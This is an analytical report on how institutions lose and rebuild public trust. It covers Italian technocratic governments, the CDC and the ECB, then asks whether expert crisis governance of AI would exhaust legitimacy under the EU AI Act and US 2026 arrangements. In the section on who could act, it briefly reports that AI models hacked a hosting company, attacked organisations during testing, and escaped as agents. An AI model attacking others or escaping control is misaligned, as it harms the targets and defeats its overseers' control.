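An institution that has failed can also apologise, open itself to an inquiry or punish those responsible. The nuclear experiments offer indirect evidence on whether this works. News that a local board had the authority to close the plant raised trust more than any other good news. The news that damaged trust most included falsified records, a cover-up and an official who lied to the government. News of a serious accident that staff had brought under control did far less damage to trust than any of these.

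Hiding a failure therefore seems to damage trust more than the failure itself does. Giving outsiders real power over an institution also seems to win back more trust than good conduct alone. If so, an inquiry that can compel evidence and impose penalties should win back more than one that can only publish advice.

A second experiment by White and Eiser helps explain why. They compared single events with policies, which govern many future events, and asked how much each would change trust in nuclear plant managers, on a scale from −3 to +3.

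| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | +0.83 | −1.55 |
| Policy | +1.69 | −1.68 |

If good and bad effects simply add up, an institution would need about two good events to make up for one bad one, but a single good policy would be enough. An apology is a single event, so on this reasoning it would achieve little unless it came with a change in the rules, such as a policy of permanent outside supervision.

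This is an inference from experiments that tested neither apologies nor punishments. The participants had not been let down by the managers they were judging, who worked in an industry rather than a public body. To test it directly, researchers would describe the same failure by a public agency to four groups, then tell one about an apology, another about an inquiry, a third about dismissals, and the fourth nothing more. They would also have to question everyone again months later, since an apology might improve people's opinion of the agency only while they are thinking about it.

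Two cases suggest that even strong measures can fail to restore trust. Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974, after congressional hearings and a criminal investigation into Watergate, yet Americans' trust in government kept falling until the 1980s. After Iceland's banks collapsed, a parliamentary commission published a detailed report on the causes in 2010, and a special court tried the former prime minister. In 2019, trust in parliament was still below its level before the collapse. It might have been even lower without the inquiry and the trial, but an inquiry also reveals failures that people had not known about.

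### New generations

Young people who never experienced a crisis may trust an institution that their elders have given up on. In spring 2025, 52% of people in the European Union trusted the EU, the highest share since 2007. The share was 59% among those aged 15 to 24 (European Commission, 2025), who were no older than about eight when the financial crisis began.

Generational replacement restores trust slowly. If a tenth of the public turns over every six years, as the American electorate did in the 1960s, and the newcomers are 7 points more trusting than the people they replace, national trust rises by about 0.1 points a year. Young people may also become less trusting as they get older.

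### Slow recovery or a lower baseline

Jonung and Roth wrote that the euro crisis had left a "scar" on trust in the ECB, which they expected to take a long time to heal. In the reservoir equation, slow healing means that r, the share of the gap that closes each year, is small, so the institution has to wait longer for its support to return. If the scar never heals, the baseline, B, has fallen, and the institution will permanently have less support to draw on in an emergency.

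A slow recovery to the old baseline and a fast recovery to a lower one can look identical for years. Suppose again that net trust in the ECB fell from 25 to −20. Trust might return to 25, closing about 9% of the gap each year. Or the baseline might have dropped to 0, with trust closing about 34% of the gap to that level each year. I chose both rates to match the reading for autumn 2019.

| Date | Slow return to 25 | Fast return to 0 | Reported net trust |
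|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | −20 | −20 | About −20 |
| Autumn 2019 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Autumn 2023 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | 0 | 16 |

In autumn 2023 a researcher would reasonably have concluded that the baseline had fallen to about 0. By spring 2026 trust was far above that, and a slow return to the old baseline looked like the better explanation, although trust had risen faster than that explanation predicts. The latest reading isn't decisive either, because trust could still drop back towards 0 if the fall in inflation gave the ECB only a temporary boost. A few uneventful years would settle the question, since trust should stay up or keep rising if the old baseline survives and fall if it doesn't.

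Statistical tests do not settle whether lost trust returns to a baseline. Jonung and Roth tested the assumption that trust has no level to which it returns (r = 0). They could not reject it for trust in the ECB (p = 0.15) or in national governments (p = 0.43), but over 20 years, a very slow return is hard to distinguish from none. They also found signs that trust, unemployment, inflation and growth move together in the long run. If so, the baseline may depend on the economy, and trust in an institution could return to its old level only when economic conditions did.

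Interviewing the same people repeatedly would better test whether the national baseline has fallen. If most people return to their own earlier level of trust but a fixed group never does, the baseline has fallen by a measurable amount, whereas if everyone's trust is still slowly rising, it has not. The panel in *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* already follows the same voters from before *Dobbs* into 2023. Further interviews could show whether the Democrats who turned against the court are starting to support it again, which Gibson acknowledges may take longer than the roughly six months he could study.

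## Whether expert-led crisis government uses up public support

An institution's support tends to return when voters can replace the people in charge or when results improve. Experts who govern in an emergency start at a disadvantage on both counts, because voters did not choose them and cannot easily remove them, and because they take over when results are bad. But many people would rather have experts than politicians manage a crisis, so expert rule might attract support that politicians could not.

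### Why expert rule might be costly

Technocracy is government by technical experts. *Why do people like technocrats?* treats its popularity as a puzzle, because technocracy separates what a government does from the choices on the ballot. People who hate an expert's policy may therefore blame the institution that put the expert in charge.

Experts' claim to rule also rests on knowing better, so a mistake counts against it. Politicians who make mistakes can still say that the public chose them. In the learning model, if people expect experts to be right nine times in ten and politicians six times in ten, and both are right seven times in ten, experts lose standing and politicians gain it.

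Failure may also reduce trust in experts outside the government and in an agency's routine work. If a cabinet of economists fails, people may think less of economists who had no part in it, whereas voters disappointed by a party can turn to a rival with other ideas. A health agency that loses trust over an emergency rule still has to persuade parents to vaccinate their children after the emergency ends.

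One objection to expert-led government applies even when the experts make no mistakes. In *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, Vittori, Paulis and colleagues (2023) summarise the political scientist Daniele Caramani's argument that technocracy assumes evidence can reveal the common good, whereas party government treats the common good as a compromise between groups that want different things. A shopkeeper who would accept some extra infections to keep his shop open may agree with the epidemiologists about every fact. If they decide without him, they overrule him on a question of values, where their training gives them no special authority. An essay in American Affairs describes a feedback loop in which technocracy and populism draw support from the same dissatisfaction, with Italy as the worst example.

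### Why it might earn support

Demand for experts in politics goes well beyond the technocratic minority. The University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* classifies 15.2% of people surveyed in ten countries as technocratic, 18.1% as populist and 14.5% as party-democratic, meaning they prefer ordinary government by parties. The populists also wanted more expertise in politics.

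Merler (2019), in *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy*, argues that under expert government people lose some of their say in decisions but may get better results, and that the net effect on satisfaction with democracy is uncertain in advance. Central banks, which are permanent expert bodies, have sometimes gained credibility by raising interest rates. An emergency makes results matter more, which should favour experts if they are competent.

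Fear probably raises the demand for experts too. An Italian study during the pandemic found that people who felt more vulnerable to Covid trusted scientists more, and that people who trusted scientists were more supportive of technocratic government, especially if they distrusted parliament. This support could fade with the threat, even if the experts have done well.

### What people would hand over to experts

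People who say they want experts to decide may want them to design policies or carry them out, but leave the final decision to others. A 2017 experiment separated these roles, using 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania. Each person chose between two ways of making policy on one of five issues: climate change, security, immigration, same-sex partnerships, or taxes and pensions. The descriptions varied at random in who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who implemented it. The table shows how many percentage points independent experts added to the chance that people would choose a process.

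| Task | Elected alternative to experts | All five issues | Climate change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | National government | +9 | +18 |
| Taking the final decision | Vote in parliament | No clear difference | +7.5 |
| Implementing it | Committee of all parties in parliament | +9 | +18 |

Giving experts the final decision made a process less attractive only in Poland, where people preferred a decision by parliament by 8 points. This suggests that people elsewhere don't object in principle to unelected decision-makers, though they preferred experts to parliament only on climate change. Technical complexity can't fully explain that exception, because people didn't prefer experts to parliament on security, which is also a technical subject. The most popular way to decide was a referendum, which beat a parliamentary vote by about 5 points.

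The gains for experts came from people with medium or low trust in politics, so experts may appeal partly because they are not politicians. The descriptions also left out what each process would decide, and people who like the idea of an expert committee on carbon emissions may stop supporting it if its decisions close their workplace.

In 2021, Vittori and colleagues showed 5,003 Italians five actual policy proposals, including a wealth tax on the richest 7% and tighter entry rules for asylum seekers. They presented each as coming from either the leader of a party supporting Mario Draghi's government or an expert minister without a party, such as Marta Cartabia, a former constitutional judge. Support, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.5 points higher when the proposal came from the expert. The difference was about 0.67 points for improving online public services, which nearly everyone wants,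 and 0.46 for the four divisive proposals.

Attaching an expert's name to a proposal raised support most among people whose politics clashed with it. On the two right-wing proposals, an expert's name added at least 1.5 points among people on the far left, and the boost shrank steadily towards the right. Vittori and colleagues conclude that technocrats may make disliked policies easier to accept. In the experiment on affirmative action, by contrast, the Supreme Court persuaded only people who already leaned its way.

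However, each right-wing proposal came from either an expert or the leader of a right-wing party. A left-wing Italian may have preferred the expert's version only because it did not carry the name of a politician he disliked. To separate trust in the expert from dislike of the politician, the experiment would have needed a third version with no name on it.

Neither experiment asked people afterwards whether they thought less of experts, so the results show how much authority experts can give a policy but not whether they lose public support by doing so.

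### Monti and Draghi

Italy has tried expert government repeatedly. Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, became prime minister in November 2011, during the euro crisis, with a cabinet made up entirely of unelected professionals and academics. About 90% of members of parliament voted for his government. But according to *Super Mario 2* (Garzia and Karremans, 2021), the parties stayed out of the cabinet because it would have to pass unpopular reforms, and left the experts to take public responsibility for the cuts.

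Monti began with 84% approval, according to Jacobin's *Italy's "National Unity" Government Is the Cutting Edge of Post-Democratic Governance* (2021). Less than three weeks after taking office, he presented a package that raised the retirement age and a property tax. Trust in him began to fall sharply and was below 50% by March 2012, where it mostly stayed until he resigned in December. Garzia and Karremans attribute the fall to austerity rather than technocracy, because spending cuts tend to damage governments of any kind.

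Trust in other institutions also fell. The table uses polls by the company ISPO, reported by Eunews in *Secondo un sondaggio Ispo nessuna fiducia nei partiti, in caduta anche Napolitano* (2012).

| Share of Italians with much or very much trust | 2010 | 2011 | November 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Giorgio Napolitano | 84% | 82% | 57% |
| Police | 85% | | 72% |
| Catholic Church | 66% | | 52% |
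| Parliament | 28% | 18% | 11% |
| Political parties | 13% | 6% | 4% |

Parliament lost 10 points of public support in the year before Monti's government and 7 during his year in office, while the parties lost 7 and then 2. On these figures, elected politicians were doing at least as much damage before he arrived, although Eunews writes that his government dealt parliament and the parties the final blow.

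President Napolitano is a better example of expert rule using up support. He had chosen Monti, and his own support fell 25 points in Monti's year, after falling 2 the year before. Italians were losing faith in many institutions at the time, but Napolitano's 27-point loss over the two years was about twice that of the police or the Church. He seems to have used his standing to support the experts and lost some of it when their policies hurt people. Other events of 2012 may have contributed, and a single series of polls is weak evidence.

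Italians still distrusted the expert government less than the politicians it had replaced. In November 2012, 82% had little or very little trust in the government, compared with 88% for parliament and 89% for the parties. Wojewoda (2012), in *The most popular technocrat in Europe*, also observed that month that Monti had a higher trust rating than elected politicians, but thought technocracy lacked the legitimacy to be a long-term solution.

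In the election of February 2013, the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party with no seats in the old parliament, drew level with the coalitions of the left and right. Monti led a centrist coalition that came fourth with about a tenth of the vote. Garzia and Karremans describe the result as punishment for the outgoing government in the worst economic crisis since the war, so voters had many reasons to punish it besides the use of experts.

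Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, became prime minister in February 2021, about ten years after Monti. Both were unelected economists, and they had the highest starting ratings of any Italian prime ministers since 1991 (Garzia and Karremans). Monti's decline had therefore not discredited expert government for long.

Draghi's cabinet included 15 party politicians, although experts held key ministries such as finance and justice. His government also had more than €200 billion of European money to distribute, whereas Monti's had to make cuts. Garzia and Karremans therefore expected Draghi's popularity to be less fragile than Monti's. Because the two governments differed in both policy and party involvement, even a large difference in their ratings would not show which factor mattered.

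Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, the only major party to oppose Draghi's government from the start, won the election of September 2022. Draghi did not run, so voters could not judge him directly, but an analysis of how Italians voted between 2019 and 2022 found that they rewarded or punished parties for their position on his government. Voters can evidently hold parties responsible for expert rule, at least when the experts depend on those parties in parliament.

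### Experts arrive in bad times

Governments usually appoint experts when things are going badly. Of the 12 euro countries studied in *From Crisis to Technocracy*, only Greece, Italy and Portugal appointed technocratic governments or finance ministers between 2011 and 2015. These were the three countries that the debt crisis hit hardest. High public debt predicted such appointments better than a fragmented parliament did. *The Rise of Technocratic Ministers in Italy* (Castaldo and Verzichelli, 2025) also considers crises as one of three main explanations for the growing number of expert ministers there.

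Comparing trust under experts with trust under politicians therefore means comparing bad times with ordinary ones, which will make experts look more harmful than they are. But experts also benefit from timing at first. They take over when people are sick of the previous government, so their opening ratings include relief at its departure. Vittori and colleagues report Merler's finding that Italians' satisfaction with democracy rose around Monti's appointment. Monti replaced Silvio Berlusconi, so the rise doesn't show that people were pleased to have experts. Some of the later fall from 84% may have been the relief wearing off.

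It is fairer to compare countries that suffered similar shocks. Trust in the national government recovered fully in Portugal, which appointed technocrats during the debt crisis, and in Ireland, which did not. It did not recover fully in Greece, which appointed them, or in Spain, which did not. Four countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but this pattern does not suggest that appointing experts determined whether trust recovered.

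### The pandemic in the United States

During the Covid pandemic, American politicians kept the legal power to close schools and businesses but often justified their decisions by citing scientists. The table shows Pew Research Center (2026) data on confidence in medical scientists to act in the public interest.

| Survey | A great deal of confidence | At least a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 24% | 84% |
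| January 2019 | 35% | 87% |
| April 2020 | 43% | 89% |
| November 2020 | 40% | 85% |
| December 2021 | 29% | 78% |
| Autumn 2023 | 25% | 78% |
| October 2025 | 29% | 79% |

Confidence was highest in April 2020, when much of the country was under orders to stay at home. Most of the decline came in 2021, and confidence has recovered little since. Confidence in scientists of all kinds fell from 87% in 2020 to 73% in 2023 (*The surprising truth about trust in science*), then regained 4 of those 14 points to reach 77% in October 2025.

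Whether this counts as lasting damage depends on the baseline. Yeager (2019) reports in *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows* that confidence in scientists rose from 78% in 2016 to 86% in January 2019. Confidence is now 9 points lower than in 2019 but only 1 point lower than in 2016, and the share of people with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists is higher than it was in 2016. Confidence may have been unusually high in the years just before the pandemic.

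The national figure also averages over a large partisan gap. In October 2025, 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 65% of Republicans (Pew Research Center).

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public-health agency, lost much more trust. In 2020, 85% of Americans trusted it, including 90% of Republicans, according to the head of KFF, a health research organisation (Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point Since* (2026)). By January 2026, 47% trusted it for reliable vaccine information, though this was a narrower question (KFF (2026)). Among Democrats, 55% did, compared with 43% of Republicans (KFF).

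Republicans lost trust in the CDC during the pandemic, while Democrats lost it after President Trump returned to office in 2025 and put Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, in charge of the health department. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reports that trust in the agency's recommendations was about 75% from 2022 to 2025, then fell to 50% in spring 2026. Among Democrats, it fell from 92% to 34% in that last year (de Beaumont Foundation's *Trust in CDC falls* (2026)). Republicans' trust in the agency on vaccines had risen by about 10 points between 2023 and 2025 (KFF), which suggests that a change of leadership can regain some people's trust in an agency while losing that of others.

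### Expertise, coercion, error or exclusion

Democrats trusted the CDC less after politicians took control of its scientists, whereas their trust should have risen if expertise itself reduced support. In February 2026, Americans were also significantly more confident in career scientists at federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders to provide trustworthy information (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*, 2026). Together with the experiments and Draghi's starting ratings, this evidence makes expertise the least convincing of the four explanations for lost support.

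Coercion alone does not explain the losses either, since confidence in medical scientists rose during the first lockdowns. People may tolerate orders while they are frightened and resent them once the threat seems smaller or the orders have gone on too long. Monti's measures permanently reduced many people's incomes, and trust began to fall as soon as he announced them. How much people lose from a measure, and for how long, may therefore matter more than whether it is compulsory.

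Monti's support also fell before anyone could know whether his package would work, which counts against error as the main cause. Garzia and Karremans credit the package with saving Italy from financial collapse. The role of error is harder to assess in the pandemic. Democrats and Republicans lived through the same mistakes by health officials but ended up 25 points apart in their confidence in scientists. The mistakes may still have mattered if they reduced confidence most among people who already had doubts, as bad news about nuclear power did. The surveys can't separate the effect of the mistakes from the effect of politicians denouncing the scientists.

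There is better evidence that support falls when people are excluded from the decision, provided exclusion means more than the absence of an election. The 2017 experiment suggests that most people don't mind experts deciding as such. But Monti passed far-reaching reforms with little or no negotiation with the groups they affected, and trust in the CDC has shifted with the party that controls it. Loyalty to the Supreme Court similarly fell after 2022 among people who had come to expect that they would always lose. However, the change in control of the CDC also changed its policies, so Democrats may be reacting to the new vaccine advice rather than to their loss of influence.

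Support is therefore most likely to fall when a government imposes heavy burdens on people who have no effective say in them. Elected governments also lose trust when they impose such burdens. Experts are more vulnerable if they govern alone, because they have no voters of their own to defend them and their opponents have no election they can hope to win. They are less vulnerable if they design and carry out measures that elected politicians have to approve, which is also the division of labour that people in the experiment accepted most readily. But Napolitano's losses suggest that whoever puts the experts in charge may also lose support.

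## Would expert crisis governance of AI spend finite legitimacy?

Nobody seems to have published this claim in full, although several writers have argued for parts of it. Daniel Slate's *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (2023) comes closest. Slate argues that existing theories justify crisis powers by the presence of an emergency. If a government acts on a forecast and prevents the emergency, that justification never appears. Slate asks when a government may rightly act, while the claim is about what the public will believe, but the problems are similar because people who live through restrictions and never see a disaster may decide that the restrictions were pointless.

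In an ECPS interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the analyst Tom Davidson warns that AI systems may start to improve themselves and compress decades of technological development into a few years, faster than democratic institutions can respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) treats the state's practical capacity to respond to an AI crisis as scarce, rather than the public's willingness to tolerate the response.

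The full argument needs five premises:

1. The body that decides has a stock of public support.
2. Its emergency measures would be unpopular.
3. Each unpopular measure lowers the stock.
4. AI moves too fast for the stock to refill between measures.
5. No other way of handling the crisis would cost less support.

Without the last premise, the argument is no objection to experts in particular, since anyone who governed the crisis would pay the same price.

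### Who could act in late 2026

The European Union has broad legal powers. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, its executive, began to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. It can fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. An emergency could run through four steps:

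1. A scientific panel alerts the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to a dangerous model, as the European Commission's *Article 90* allows. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to this panel.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and decides whether to act on it, under the European Commission's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).
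3. If it acts, it can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission appoint outside experts for this and request access to the source code.
4. The Commission may then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it turn a company's promises into binding commitments.

The experts can issue warnings, but the decision belongs to the Commission, a political body whose members do not stand for election to it. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

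The Commission has moved cautiously so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude attacked three organisations during testing. A Commission spokesman responded in September that the EU could even recall models "in extreme cases" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. A spokesperson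 said the Commission had so far only asked them for information.

The United States relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

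In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter requires it to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, so it seems to have gained no new emergency powers. Clayton must also plan responses to AI-enabled threats (Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*). The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, mainly to coordinate law enforcement (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence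 Task Force*).

AI companies can act faster than either government because they don't need anyone's permission to pause their own training runs or withhold a model, but they can't make their competitors do the same.

| Body | Kind | What it can do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Expert | Send alerts and give advice |
| European Commission, with its AI Office | Political, with expert staff | Inspect models, impose fines, request restrictions or a recall |
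| Super Intelligence Force | Political | Plan and recommend |
| AI companies | Private | Pause or withdraw their own models |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Private experts | Check a company's safeguards and report to its board |

Neither group of experts in the table can order anyone to do anything. Experts would therefore probably govern an AI crisis through deference, with politicians announcing whatever their scientists recommended, as many did during the pandemic.

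China has a more settled emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the country's emergency law divides a response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, and that a national standards committee has adopted such a framework for AI. Polls in China could hardly test whether expert crisis governance uses up finite legitimacy, since people there have reason to be careful about what they tell interviewers.

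### A reservoir or a loan

Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998) found that older national high courts enjoy more support than younger ones. If the same is true of agencies, a new body set up to handle AI would start with little support. Age may not be the cause, however. Old courts are mostly in stable democracies, and courts that the public despised might not have survived.

A new institution can start with plenty of support, as the European Central Bank did. That support probably came from trust in other institutions, since people's opinions of them and of the bank are so alike. The AI Office would presumably draw on trust in the EU, which about half of its citizens trust. National governments may have less trust to pass on to a new body. The Tony Blair Institute's commentary *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) attributes low trust in government to living costs, failing public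 services and weak infrastructure, all unrelated to AI.

Borrowed support has two drawbacks. The leader who lends it may lose public support, as President Napolitano seems to have done after he put Mario Monti's experts in charge of Italy. Support can also disappear when the leader changes, as Democrats' trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did after Trump returned to office. The Super Intelligence Force is especially vulnerable to a change of president because it answers directly to him. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the AI companies' dealings of the past two years. Any body close to both the companies and the president could be drawn into that fight.

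The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. A new AI body would have some support, but much of it would come from the reputations of other institutions, and its mistakes could damage institutions that have nothing to do with AI. A body that already has a reputation would use up its own support. Chatham House (2026), a research institute in London, recommends that governments fund larger mandates for crisis response and that international organisations prepare tools to use when a crisis affects their existing work.

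### Would the measures be unpopular?

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this about promoting innovation.

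A body that slowed AI down would therefore start with support from most of the public, contrary to the assumption behind the claim. The people who use AI most wouldn't necessarily oppose such a body. Adults under 30 are more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60, even though young adults lead in adopting it.

But these poll questions are about the pace of AI, so they don't measure how people would react if an emergency measure took something away from them. A shop owner may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still be furious when such a measure shuts down the program that handles his orders. The experiments on expert decision-making had the same weakness.

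The effect on legitimacy also depends heavily on the measure. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of a company's turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Few people will think less of the Commission for that ban. A recall of a model that millions of people use at work would be much harder to defend.

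Support for a slowdown could also fade or split by party. Republicans and Democrats were already 22 points apart on the pace of AI in September, before any American authority had forced a slowdown. Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. If he campaigned against an expert body that ordered a slowdown, Republicans might lose trust in it as quickly as they did in the government's health experts. On present evidence, the premise that crisis measures would be unpopular is false for a first, moderate measure, but more plausible for a severe one or for the fifth in a row.

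### How much support each measure would cost

The stock equation gives a rough idea of how much the number of measures matters. The illustrative institution used earlier has a baseline of 60 and a floor of 40, regains 15% of the gap to its baseline each year, and loses 2 points per unpopular decision. With one such decision a year, support settles at about 47, but with four it settles at 60 − 8/0.15, or about 7, which is far below the floor.

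However, support takes years to fall that far. At four decisions a year, it would be at 52 after one year and 45 after two, and it would fall below the floor in the third.

The equation can also include popular measures and the support lost by doing nothing. If all causes together lower the institution's support by a net k points a year, it settles at 60 − k/0.15. The table assumes that a popular measure adds 0.5 points, a quarter of what an unpopular one takes away, because people tend to react more strongly to bad news. None of the figures comes from a survey.

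| What happens each year | Yearly loss (k) | Support after 1 year | After 3 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unpopular measure | 2 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Four unpopular measures | 8 | 52 | 39 | 7 |
| Two unpopular and two popular measures | 3 | 57 | 52 | 40 |
| One unpopular and three popular measures | 0.5 | 59.5 | 59 | 57 |
| Four unpopular measures that visibly prevent harm, for which people give 4 points of credit | 4 | 56 | 50 | 33 |
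| No measures, and harm that costs 6 points | 6 | 54 | 45 | 20 |

If half of the measures are popular, the institution's legitimacy settles exactly at its floor. If three-quarters are, the emergency hardly affects its legitimacy. The claim therefore depends heavily on the mix of measures, which the September poll suggests could be fairly favourable.

Doing nothing also has a price if people blame the institution for the harm that follows. Suppose inaction would cost h points a year, and the measures prevent a share e of that loss. Acting then costs cn + (1 − e)h points, where n is the number of unpopular measures and c the cost of each. Inaction costs h. Acting therefore leaves the institution with more support whenever

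eh > cn

Four unpopular measures lower support for the institution by 8 points a year. If they prevent half the harm, acting preserves more support than inaction only if inaction would have lowered it by more than 16 points. For a single measure that prevents half the harm, the threshold is 4 points.

This partly answers Slate's paradox. An institution benefits from preventing a disaster even if nobody is grateful, because it avoids the blame. Suppose its measures lower its public support by 8 points but prevent a disaster that would have lowered it by 20. It ends the year 12 points better off than if it had done nothing. But its polls show only the 8-point fall, and its critics will hold that against it.

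Inaction may damage a new body's legitimacy much less than an old one's, since people seldom blame an agency they have never heard of and are more likely to blame the companies or the president. In the September poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A science teacher in Utah complained to the Associated Press that Trump was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. This suggests that inaction is already hurting Trump politically, but some of the 67% surely disapprove of almost everything he does.

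The loss of 2 points per decision is the weakest number in the calculation. Ordinary Supreme Court rulings seem to reduce loyalty to the court by almost nothing, but loyalty fell by about 12 points after *Dobbs*. Two AI measures that each lowered loyalty by 12 points would take the illustrative institution from 60 to 36, below its floor. If each measure had only the effect of an ordinary ruling, the institution could take many of them and stay above the floor.

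Most of the EU's powers look more like the ordinary kind. They are aimed at a handful of companies, and a decision the public never notices uses up no legitimacy. Few voters will know that the AI Office asked to see source code. The damage would come from measures that impose a heavy, visible burden on many people who had no say, such as shutting down data centres that a region depends on for work. Losing in court could also do damage. If the Commission ordered a recall and a court ruled that the Act didn't allow it, people could conclude that the Commission had broken the rules, and a decision seen that way may lower the baseline itself.

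### Whether AI is too fast for support to refill

Lost support can take many years to return, as it did for the European Central Bank. The claim is right about speed insofar as support would have almost no time to recover if dangerous AI systems appeared every few months and each called for an unpopular response.

An institution doesn't need to regain support during a short emergency, though, if it starts with enough. The illustrative institution has enough support for ten unpopular decisions in quick succession, but a new body with a baseline of 45 would have enough for only two. Faster AI could shorten a crisis as well as crowd more decisions into it, so the effect on support depends on the total number of unpopular measures taken before the danger passes. The argument about speed is strongest for a long series of emergencies, each of which starts before the institution has recovered from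 the last.

If people judge an institution by its results, support can also recover as quickly as good results arrive. An AI agency that handled three incidents in a year, whether well or badly, would give people more evidence than a court gives them in a decade.

Speed leaves no time to rebuild public support, but it may do more harm by making each measure use up more of that support. Officials who have two days to decide can't consult the businesses they are about to close, so the people who bear the burden will probably also feel shut out.

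### What the alternatives would cost

Elected politicians are the obvious alternative to experts, but Americans don't trust them much on AI. Only 31% approve of how Trump is dealing with it. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job. But in October 2025, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. The questions differ too much for exact comparison, and confidence in scientists doesn't amount to a wish to be governed by them. Even so, politicians would probably enter an AI emergency with less trust than experts, though they have the advantage that voters can remove them afterwards.

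Leaving the matter to the companies would use up hardly any public authority. Even the heads of companies that build the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. But a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, and the White House accord can't stop them. If the voluntary approach failed, the government would face a worse crisis and be blamed for waiting.

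In the United States, the realistic alternative to expert governance may be a president with emergency powers. The speaker in a lecture published by the legal research institute LawAI expects AI crises to expand those powers and concentrate authority in the White House. An essay in New Humanist warns that democracies may suspend freedoms out of fear of AI. Unlike experts, a president who governs by decree has a party to defend him, but roughly half the country may oppose him from the first day.

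The 2008 financial crisis is a useful precedent for expert crisis governance of AI. Chatham House describes a highly centralised response in which central banks and finance ministries arranged bailouts and guarantees very quickly, and critics objected to the power this gave them. Yet the European Central Bank seems to have lost more trust because of the economic damage than because of its own emergency measures. If the same is true of AI, an institution could lose more support by handling a crisis timidly than by handling it firmly.

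The premise that no alternative would use up less support is thus the hardest of the five to defend. Having experts advise while politicians decide would probably use up less support than having experts rule alone. The EU already gives its AI Office only two weeks to process an alert, and a legislature can approve the main rules before a crisis begins, which weakens any reply from the claim's supporters that this arrangement is too slow.

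Low poll numbers also don't settle whether an institution should act. An institution that used up all its support to prevent a catastrophe might have been right to do so, since the reservoir exists to sustain unpopular decisions. The loss of support is an objection only if a measure that used less of it would have worked as well, or if the institution will need that support for a greater danger later.

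### Safeguards

Chatham House proposes that governments create crisis powers in advance, with fixed conditions for using them and democratic accountability. A trigger that everyone knows beforehand should look fairer than a rule that officials invent once they know whom it will hurt. Britain, for one, is badly placed to do this because its National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out.

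Time limits on emergency powers would prevent a one-year loss of public support from lasting a decade. The pandemic weakly supports this reasoning, because Americans lost confidence in medical scientists mostly after the first lockdowns. But time limits suit some dangers badly, since a dangerous model doesn't become safe after 90 days. If officials keep renewing the powers, each renewal is another decision that people may resent.

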